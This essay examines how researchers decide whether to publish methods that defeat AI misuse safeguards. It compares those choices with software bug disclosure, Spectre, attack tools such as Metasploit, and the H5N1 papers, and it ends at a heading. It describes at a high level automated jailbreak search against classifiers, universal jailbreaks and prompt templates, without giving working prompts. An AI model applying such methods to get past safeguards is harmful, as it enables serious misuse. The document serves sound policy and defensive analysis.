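# Publication norms for general attack algorithms against AI misuse safeguards

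## Single exploits, general attack algorithms and the ways to release them

Publication norms for attack algorithms are the rules, most of them unwritten, by which researchers decide how much to reveal about methods that defeat AI models' safeguards. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about when to publish a software flaw, and biologists about when to publish an experiment that might help someone start an epidemic. The AI case is awkward because some researchers now find methods that keep producing new ways past a model's safeguards, so a developer gains very little by blocking just one of those ways.

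### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The most basic is refusal training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. The model keeps most of its dangerous knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place.

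Many developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Classifiers miss some harmful content and block some that is harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. As a result, users have some ordinary work refused. Developers also monitor users across requests. A user who repeatedly triggers the filter may receive a warning, lose some access temporarily or lose the account, as Clifford explains in *Preventing AI Misuse*. Some developers also have staff review the conversations that a classifier has flagged. Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers combine them and hope that the next will stop an attacker who gets past one.

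A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks only elicit an answer that the developer had blocked out of caution, while others unlock one particular harmful behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks models to help developers defend them, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Finding jailbreaks had become harder, though. Of two leading models released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak for questions about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, while the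 other took more than 7 hours and a jailbreak that the team had to invent. In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, found Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol robust to every jailbreak it tried, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 open to numerous universal ones. A model that resists every jailbreak in one test can still be vulnerable to others. In the same month, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had drawn help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model that resists all jailbreaks.

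### One attack, or a source of attacks

A single exploit is one working attack, such as a prompt or code that uses a particular software bug. A general attack algorithm is a procedure for generating new working attacks, so blocking one attack does not stop it from producing others.

Suppose a researcher writes a prompt by hand that gets a developer's model to answer questions about nerve agents, and reports it to the developer. The developer adds the prompt and some close variants to the classifier's training data and checks that the classifier now catches them. Anyone who finds the prompt online a month later can't use it. Now suppose the researcher instead found the prompt by running a program that searches for such prompts. The developer can block it in the same way, but the researcher can run the program again against the improved classifier and get another. This will keep happening until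 the developer takes away something the program depends on, such as the freedom to make a very large number of attempts without losing the account, and that can mean rebuilding part of the defence.

AISI made the same distinction when it announced an attack on classifiers in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, calling it a general algorithm as opposed to a "one-off, patchable attack". The idea has a precedent in computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, and that a particular attack is only evidence of it. A developer can get by for a while by blocking a single exploit without fixing the flaw, but this doesn't work against an algorithm that keeps finding the flaw.

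A universal jailbreak differs from a general attack algorithm. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, but it may be a single fixed piece of text, which a developer can block. A general attack algorithm can produce new jailbreaks after a block, and each of these may be universal or narrow.

Many findings fall between single exploits and general attack algorithms. A prompt template, for example, is a fixed wording with a gap for any request, and the same template may work on models from several companies. Unlike an algorithm, it doesn't generate new attacks, so a person has to reword it once developers block it. If the rewording takes five minutes, the template and the person together work much like an algorithm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four models that FAR.AI tested.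 The "algorithm" in that case was little more than combining known techniques, and nobody could have kept it secret.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmark group MLCommons, tested eight models against known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons published the scores and the broad categories of attack, but withheld the reusable templates, the exact prompts and the code.

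### What the decision turns on

The harm a publication can do depends on its uplift, the help an attacker gains beyond what was already available, and this changes over time. Anthropic's July 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when (in the example) no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would have a capability gain of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

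The uplift from a published attack method is measured against two baselines, what the attacker could do without the unlocked model and how easily the attacker could have unlocked it without the new method. Even an ingenious algorithm gives little uplift if the model contains no dangerous knowledge, or if a prompt copied from social media would have unlocked it. Maple and colleagues applied a similar test to every piece of information they considered releasing, asking whether it merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

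Whether a fix exists and how long it takes matter just as much. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right about different findings. A few examples could well be enough to catch a template and its close variants, but are less likely to be enough against a program that searches for whatever the current classifier misses.

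Publishing is more dangerous when no fix exists, and Anthropic's draft scale allows graders to raise the severity of a jailbreak for that reason. But there is also less reason to wait, since there is no repair date to wait for and other people may find the method in the meantime.

The number of models an attack method affects determines who needs to know about it. If the method works against only one company's classifier, one private message reaches everyone who can fix the problem. If it works against six companies' models, any developer that isn't told stays exposed, but each additional recipient could leak the method.

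Methods also differ in the access and skill they require. Some require a copy of the model, while others need only an ordinary account. Some cost a few dollars, while others take weeks of an expert's time. These differences determine whether withholding details is useful, because leaving out part of a method protects people only if the missing part is hard to reconstruct. Releasing code reduces the skill an attacker needs to the ability to run someone else's program.

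A single exploit usually stops working when the developer blocks it or replaces the model, but a general attack algorithm can remain useful for as long as developers use the kind of defence it works against, possibly through several generations of models. Defenders benefit from this too, because they can use the algorithm to test each new version before release.

Several of these considerations change for open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and its maker cannot recall or patch the copies already out. AISI notes that cheap, basic techniques remove the trained-in refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier that came with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls external safeguards on such models trivial to disable. Developers are trying to build in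 some resistance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its open-weight gpt-oss models did not reach the company's high capability thresholds even after deliberately hostile retraining. The same report adds that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples.

So an embargo, an agreed period in which a finding stays private, does not help fix an open-weight model already in circulation. At best it helps with the next release. Maple and colleagues conclude that publishing attacks on such models is especially risky. A counterargument is that publishing a jailbreak gives almost no help to someone who can remove the refusals by retraining. This holds for attackers with some technical ability. It is weaker for people who could paste in a prompt but could not retrain a model.

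### The range of release choices

Researchers with a general attack algorithm have more options than publishing or withholding it. The table lists the options from most closed to most open.

| Choice | Who learns of the method | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody but the finders | Nothing | Never, unless someone else finds it |
| Private report | One or more affected developers | The full method | As soon as the finders report it |
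| Managed access | People whose identity and purpose someone has checked | Details that the public does not get | After approval |
| Redacted publication | Everyone | What the method achieves and its general idea, without the details needed to repeat it | On publication |
| Publication after an embargo | Developers first, then everyone | The full method for developers, and usually most of it for the public | Developers at once, the public after the agreed period |
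| Full publication with code | Everyone | The method and a working program | At once |

Several of these release methods can be combined, because an embargo controls timing and redaction controls detail. The public version of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), for instance, omits the code and came out at least six weeks after the affected companies were notified.

Staying silent about an attack protects users only while nobody else finds it, and it leaves the developer without a warning. A private report can warn the developer, but only if somebody reads it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological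 and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign secrecy agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Under such terms, governments, the public and other developers may never learn about a privately reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives reports, passes them to every affected party and coordinates publication.

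Managed access addresses the complaint that nobody can check a result whose evidence is secret. MLCommons reserves its attacks and the models' answers for authorised auditors and researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code so far. A further reason to withhold benchmark material is that a developer could train a model on published test prompts and earn a better score without making the model safer.

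*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wear down over a long conversation, combined redaction with managed access. The paper omits the successful prompts because they might help attackers, but offers them to researchers on request. The three companies received no notice before publication, on the ground that the general techniques were already well known. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because prompts worth hiding from attackers were presumably also worth sending to the companies that could have blocked them.

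Publication after an embargo is the last stage of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw and then, after an agreed time, tell the public. This became the settled practice in computer security after long quarrels between researchers and software vendors. The private notice allows time for a repair, and the later publication informs everyone else whom the flaw affects. Full publication with code has no embargo. It lets anyone check the result, test their own system and build on the work. Maple and colleagues point out that the public test suite JailbreakBench requires this kind of openness for submissions.

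Researchers who first report an attack privately can still publish it later, but they cannot take back code they have posted. MLCommons therefore treated every release decision as irreversible and judged its material by the worst harm it could realistically do, not by the harm expected in a typical case.

Whether to publish a general attack algorithm then depends on whether publication would help defenders more than attackers. For ordinary software, Anthropic notes, the security community has long held that a responsibly published report helps the people who can repair a flaw more than those who would exploit it. That reasoning depends on the flaw being fixable soon. It also leaves open whether the decision should belong to the researcher who found the method, the developer whose model it defeats, a government, or a body independent of all three. When AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security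 Centre welcomed public reporting programmes for safeguard flaws in 2025, they listed how open such programmes should be among the questions still needing research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

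## Software security: disclosing bugs, classes of bug and attack tools

Programmers were arguing about when to reveal flaws long before language models existed. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. A month later DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could employ enough experts for so many kinds of machine and network, so the centre would build up contacts among technical experts, site managers and officials, and bring them together when something went wrong. The centre still exists as CERT/CC, and its procedure is a good guide to how coordinated disclosure works.

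### From report to advisory

A researcher who reports a bug to a vendor and gets no reply can ask CERT/CC for help. Its staff check each report and turn down some valid ones because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they take the case, they contact the vendor and plan to publish after an embargo, typically 45 days from their first attempt at contact.

During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. Other companies may have built the same image-reading code into their products, so CERT/CC tries to get the patch to them privately before publication. CERT/CC or the vendor also gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. A week or two before the agreed date, CERT/CC sends the vendor and the researcher a draft of the advisory for comment. It then publishes the advisory,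 usually alongside the vendor's own notice, so that users know what the flaw is and how to protect themselves.

If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the other affected companies, sends a reminder and publishes anyway. CERT/CC makes the final decisions about its own advisory, but the researcher still owns her finding and may publish it whenever she likes, so the embargo depends on her cooperation.

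In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a default of publishing flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC (2000) explained that people who reported flaws and saw nothing happen often felt they had to publish to force the vendor to act. It rejected a shorter period because large organisations would already find 45 days hard to meet. It also refused to distribute working exploits, arguing that they benefit few people compared with the number harmed when attackers use them.

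Some specialists thought 45 days was far too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that keeping quiet until a vendor had a fix would help "the bad guys", who did not need 45 days. He also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the same default, but CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Before publication, it tells anyone it trusts who can help with the fix, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable. It may also warn critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk. A general attack algorithm resembles the flaws that are given extra time, because the defender may have to rebuild something rather than correct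 a line of code.

### What a deadline is for

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made a longer deadline famous. Its members had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, but according to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days, after which it would publish the details with or without a patch.

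A vendor has little reason to fix a bug quickly if it believes nobody else knows about it. Part of the case for a deadline is that this belief is often wrong. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who had access to a private collection of exploits, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied bugs reported in browsers and other widely used software, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. The samples differ a good deal, so the gap between the estimates is not surprising. On either estimate, most secret bugs stayed secret for a year, but a vendor with hundreds of them could expect attackers to know some.

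By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them before a patch was available. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group and the team was assessing its own policy. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fixed the bugs it reported ahead of those reported without a deadline.

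Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed bug has a roughly neutral effect on attackers. A modern attack usually needs several bugs in sequence, and the team typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. The team makes the same argument for releasing proof-of-concept code, a short program demonstrating that a bug is real: defenders can use it to test their repairs, while attackers would still have a lot of work to do. This seems right for a single memory error in a browser, but it's less reassuring for a program that produces finished jailbreaks, because the attacker has nothing left to build.

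Project Zero has adjusted its rule several times. In 2021 it began waiting a further 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a bug, the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. The announcement contains no technical details. The team wanted to help companies that build other firms' components into their own products (Willis, 2025). A chipmaker may have a fix ready for months before a phone company passes it on, and the phone company may not know to ask for it.

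Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. Schneier also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in a competitor's product. The same objection could apply to an AI company that publishes an attack on a rival's safeguards.

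### AI and the deadlines in 2026

AI has made bugs much easier to find, and several organisations changed their rules in 2026 as a result. In November Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and announced that it would publish every bug 90 days after reporting it, with the period falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives three reasons. Attackers can use language models to find bugs too, so an unpublished bug is less likely to stay secret. Attackers can also work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, which makes it pointless to hide the details for another month while users update. And the team now finds several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

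For now, the change delays some publications and brings others forward. Under the old rule, the details of a bug patched on day 20 became public on day 50, but now they come out on day 90. A bug patched on day 90 used to stay private until day 120, and its details now come out on day 90 too. Once the period falls to 30 days, almost everything will come out sooner than it did under the old rule.

Vendors had asked Project Zero not to shorten the deadline in one step. Attackers would get details of unfixed bugs while companies were still speeding up their repairs, and a company that knew it could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Vendors might also put Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere. Silvanovich accepted that embargoes still have some short-term value and phased in the change.

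Anthropic uses its Claude models to find bugs in open-source software. From January 2027 it will shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days for all flaws to 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same bug independently, but the company now sees this happening more often. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

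The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rules under which people who find a bug with AI should send the fix through the ordinary public process, with no embargo, and send the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately. The security team had noticed that several researchers tended to find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day, and concluded that secrecy "would protect nobody". This is in effect redacted publication, because everyone can see the fix but an attacker still has to work out how to exploit the bug.

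These changes are not universal. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the security company VulnCheck still gives vendors 120 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Cisco, citing the same advances in AI, has decided to publish less about some lower-risk flaws it finds in its own products, so that customers can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets the maintainers decide who learns of them first.

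A shorter deadline only helps if somebody can do the repair in time. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629. Some of the reports were only days old, and many had gone out without an outside check, so these figures probably understate the true repair rate. Still, maintainers are struggling. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams". People who handle such reports said much the same at a July meeting, adding that automation had given them little relief (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026). Deadlines were designed to put pressure on companies that had the resources to move faster. More pressure does little to help a volunteer with 200 unread reports,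 so Anthropic tries to include a patch with each report and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

Anthropic's public ledger is another way to handle findings that must stay private. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once the company releases them, anyone can check that they match. A researcher with an unpublished attack on AI safeguards could likewise publish a hash of it and later prove that she had the attack at the time.

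### Spectre and Meltdown

Deadlines work best for a bug with one owner and one repair. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, had no single owner or repair. They come from a technique that nearly all fast processors use. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program can detect those traces by timing how quickly the processor fetches data. An attacker who can trigger a suitable wrong prediction can use the traces to read passwords or encryption keys. Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre made other programs leak their own data, and it affected Intel chips, AMD chips and chips based on ARM designs.

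Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the three companies on 1 June 2017. Fixing them required new processor code and changes to every major operating system and to web browsers, so Google waived its 90-day rule. The companies chose 9 January 2018 as the publication date. Project Zero records the actual period as 216 days, the longest exception on its list. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years.

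Intel told a small group of large companies about the flaws, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba knew before the US government did, and Intel later confirmed to Congress that it had not told US-CERT, the government's cyber emergency team, before the news broke. CERT/CC, which exists to coordinate such cases, also learned of the flaws only when the public did. It first advised users to replace their processors, but soon withdrew that advice. The volunteers behind the FreeBSD operating system were told only in late December, and those behind OpenBSD were not told at all. Smaller cloud companies such as Scaleway and Packet had to improvise, and shared what they knew in a chat group.

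The secret came out six days early, mostly because Linux programmers work in public. In autumn 2017 they began a large and unusually urgent change to separate the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that AMD's chips did not need the change and named the kind of speculative memory access they did not allow, which was a strong hint about the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel processors had a serious design flaw, and the companies published the next day.

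Other researchers had found the flaws independently in 2017, including teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology. A seven-month embargo on an important discovery was already risky before AI made rediscovery more common. But an earlier release would have left users without patches. Even with seven months to prepare, Intel had to ask customers in late January to stop installing some of its new processor code because it was causing unexpected restarts.

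The companies Intel left out had to catch up when attackers could already read the same papers. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor, because it has found that wider sharing raises the risk of leaks, slows patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Intel's choice of companies covered most of the world's computers, but it also gave the largest firms an advantage over smaller competitors, and no independent body had agreed to it.

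New variants kept coming because the first repairs did not remove the cause. Speculation makes processors fast, and nobody was willing to give it up, so engineers blocked particular ways of exploiting it. Other researchers now knew the principle and looked for ways that were still open. In May 2018 Google and Microsoft revealed another form of Spectre. Foreshadow followed in August and broke into the protected area where Intel chips keep especially sensitive data. A further family of attacks appeared in May 2019, Retbleed in July 2022, and Downfall in August 2023 after almost a year under embargo.

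Publishing Spectre showed researchers where to look, and a long series of new attacks followed. But the weaknesses were already in the chips, and publication also prompted repairs that private warnings to a few chipmakers could not have achieved. Browser makers, for example, made their clocks less precise and put websites into separate processes. Security companies have not documented a major criminal campaign based on Spectre or Meltdown, though perhaps only because criminals have easier methods. The comparison with AI is closest where several developers rely on the same kind of classifier, because a repair for one attack may leave the shared weakness in place, and the published idea will help people find the next attack.

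### Public attack tools

A public attack tool does much of the work that a description of a flaw leaves to the attacker. The best-known example is Metasploit, which the security researcher HD Moore released in 2003. It is a free collection of exploits in a standard format. The user picks an exploit that suits the target, adds code to run after the break-in, such as a program that gives remote control, and launches the two together. Before Metasploit, someone who wanted to test a network often had to find exploit code on obscure websites, repair it and risk running malicious code that its author had hidden inside.

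Supporters argue that defenders need published attack tools more than attackers do, because serious attackers already have their own, while a hospital's two-person security team does not. A working demonstration can also persuade a manager to pay for a repair when a written warning has not. Defenders can use the tools to check whether a patch works and whether an attack sets off their alarms. Students learn how attacks happen, and security companies can study the tool and write rules to detect it.

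Critics answer that a free, well-maintained tool gives criminals research and engineering they would otherwise have to pay for. It helps unskilled attackers most, since they could not have written it themselves. Defenders have to respond on thousands of machines at once, and many small organisations never run the tool or read the rules for detecting it. CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits in 2000 because it took this view of who gains.

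The dispute intensified in March 2021, when a researcher used GitHub, a software-sharing site that Microsoft owns, to publish code that exploited newly patched flaws in Microsoft's email server. Attackers were already breaking into tens of thousands of these servers. GitHub removed the code, and many researchers accused it of protecting its parent company. GitHub rewrote its rules that June. It now explicitly allows exploit code for research, but may restrict code that people are using in an ongoing attack.

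Another approach, a form of managed access, is to sell the tool only to buyers the seller has checked. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program from 2012 that imitates a skilled intruder, is sold this way. Criminals obtained cracked copies and used them widely, including in ransomware attacks on hospitals. In 2023 Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, and Microsoft won a US court order to take down servers running illegal copies. Two years later Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it saw had fallen by 80%. The checks had slowed the tool's spread but not prevented it. Fortra could still act against the copies years later because they had to communicate with servers on the internet. A published attack algorithm that runs on the attacker's own computer would be much harder to act against.

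Metasploit differs from a general attack algorithm in that most of its exploits use known bugs, so a fully patched machine is safe from them. Other public tools last longer because they rely on normal features of the operating system. Mimikatz, for instance, which the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released in 2011, extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. Microsoft has had to add protections over many years, and no single patch has made the tool useless.

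Fuzzers are even closer to an algorithm that generates new attacks. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash, and each crash may reveal a new bug. Michał Zalewski released a very effective one, American Fuzzy Lop, in 2013, and both attackers and defenders adopted it. In 2016 Google began running fuzzers continuously on important open-source programs so that maintainers could fix bugs before attackers found them. Publication worked out well because each discovery led to a repair that removed a real flaw. Whether publishing a jailbreak generator would work out as well depends on whether developers can use its output to make lasting improvements to their safeguards.

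### What researchers have measured

Much of the argument about publication relies on anecdotes, but a few studies have counted attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec, used records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched for them in records from before each flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 for which nobody had previously identified this early use.

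These early attacks lasted 312 days on average and mostly hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws also rose steeply. Both sides of the debate can cite these results. Secrecy had not protected the victims, some of whom were under attack for more than two years, but disclosure was followed by attacks on far more people.

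The study can't show how much of the increase came from disclosure itself, because it compares the same flaws before and after disclosure, without a similar group that stayed secret. Disclosure often coincides with a patch, which attackers can study, and news coverage, which alerts them to the flaw. Attackers had already targeted all 18 flaws before disclosure, so these were not typical bugs. The study also uses the date each flaw was disclosed, not the date working code was released.

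*Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports that began in 2018, combined the public catalogue of vulnerabilities with collections of exploit code and records of real attacks. The reports came from Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Attackers used about 2% of published vulnerabilities, and were seven times as likely to use one with public exploit code as one without.

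That is a strong association, and useful to anyone deciding what to repair first, but it doesn't mean that publishing the code multiplies the risk by seven. Researchers and criminals both prefer to write exploits for popular software and for flaws that are easy to use. Sometimes a researcher publishes code because attacks have already begun. Later work in the series followed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had used and compared the dates of patches, exploit code and attacks. When the code came out before the patch, attackers gained a head start of about 47 days on defenders. The dates help establish which event came first, but they don't show what attackers would have done if the code had stayed private, because the flaws with early code may have been the most attractive ones anyway.

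In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer collected 129 open-source attack tools and libraries, then searched malicious software and published reports on hacking groups for signs of their code. He found that attackers at every level used them, from ordinary criminals to groups working for governments. Tools for controlling a computer remotely and libraries that hide malicious code inside another program's memory were especially popular. Because he traced the code itself, his evidence of reuse is more direct than a correlation between dates.

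Litvak's map doesn't show what the attackers would have done without public libraries. A government's hackers could have written most of these libraries themselves, and perhaps chose public ones to save time or to make their work harder to trace. A less capable criminal might have given up, or bought something similar. Attackers rarely adopted tools that took a lot of expertise to use, even powerful ones. This suggests that ease of use affects how much a release helps attackers, although some of the difficult tools may have done jobs that few attackers needed.

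Litvak therefore suggested that authors who publish an attack tool could leave it hard to use, or give its output unusual features that defenders can recognise. For example, the forged login tickets that Mimikatz creates last ten years by default, whereas a normal Windows ticket lasts ten hours, so an alert administrator can spot them. Attackers can change the setting, but many don't bother.

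## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

By 2011, two groups of virologists had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use because flu affects them in some of the ways it affects people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other, a Japanese and American group. A software vendor can patch a flaw it learns about, but the nearest thing to a patch for these viruses was a vaccine, and vaccines take months to make and longer to distribute.

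H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with a confirmed infection, but almost all of them had caught it from birds. Nobody knew whether the virus could pass easily between mammals. The two groups showed that it could, after relatively few genetic changes. Health officials needed to know this, but the details might also help someone start a pandemic.

### The decisions, from December 2011 to June 2012

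Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, how much of the two papers the journals should print.

The board agreed unanimously that the papers should not be published in full. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), dated 20 December, set out its advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department passed this advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need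 for them.

NSABB's members explained their recommendation in an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They admitted that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and skills of unknown people. But they thought the possible harm was unusually large, and that society could get most of the benefit from the basic result alone. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

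On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. The journals separately agreed to hold the papers. The pause on experiments lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was unworkable and that full publication would be better for public health. Before publication, they wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of the safety conditions for work on the new viruses.

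NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, once he had clarified some scientific points. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. These members did not think the mutations produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help surveillance teams. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that mattered to their health.

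The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's paper contained. They thought the altered virus spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could soon help someone misuse the research. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because his group had used milder strains.

The board had also seen unpublished data and heard a classified briefing, so outsiders could not fully check why so many members had changed their minds. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the researchers had been able to explain how few changes the viruses already in circulation would need. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

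### Why redaction failed

NSABB had recommended redaction on the assumption that the government could get the missing details to the people who needed them, but nobody worked out how. Vaccine makers and virologists in many countries would need the list of mutations, as would laboratories that test samples from dead poultry. The Geneva participants discussed who would qualify, which organisation would decide, how it would send the information securely and whether the recipients could keep it confidential. They found no existing mechanism for this and thought national and international law would make it difficult to create one quickly.

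American export rules were part of the difficulty. They exempt publicly available research, but not technical details about a dangerous pathogen that researchers withhold from the public. Sending those details to a foreign laboratory could therefore require a licence.

A restricted list of recipients would also have raised a question of fairness. The viruses in the experiments had come through WHO's network for sharing flu samples. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted rules under which countries that share viruses also share in the benefits. A country that had supplied samples might reasonably have stopped doing so if Americans decided whether its scientists could see the results.

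The Geneva group also doubted that redaction would hide much, because both teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that health laboratories urgently needed the details, since they could presumably have worked them out too. The two claims may be compatible if filling the gaps meant repeating the experiments. A well-equipped hostile laboratory might do that, but nobody wanted dozens of surveillance laboratories to try.

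By December 2011 it was late to keep the work secret, because Fouchier had already announced the main result in Malta. NSABB itself argued that officials should deal with such problems early in a project, not when "a manuscript is ready for publication".

When the board voted to publish, it also urged the government to build a system of managed access, because it expected other findings that should stay restricted. The dissenters agreed. The board had no such system to use in 2012, though researchers later made managed access work for AI-designed proteins that evade DNA screening.

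### The Dutch export licence

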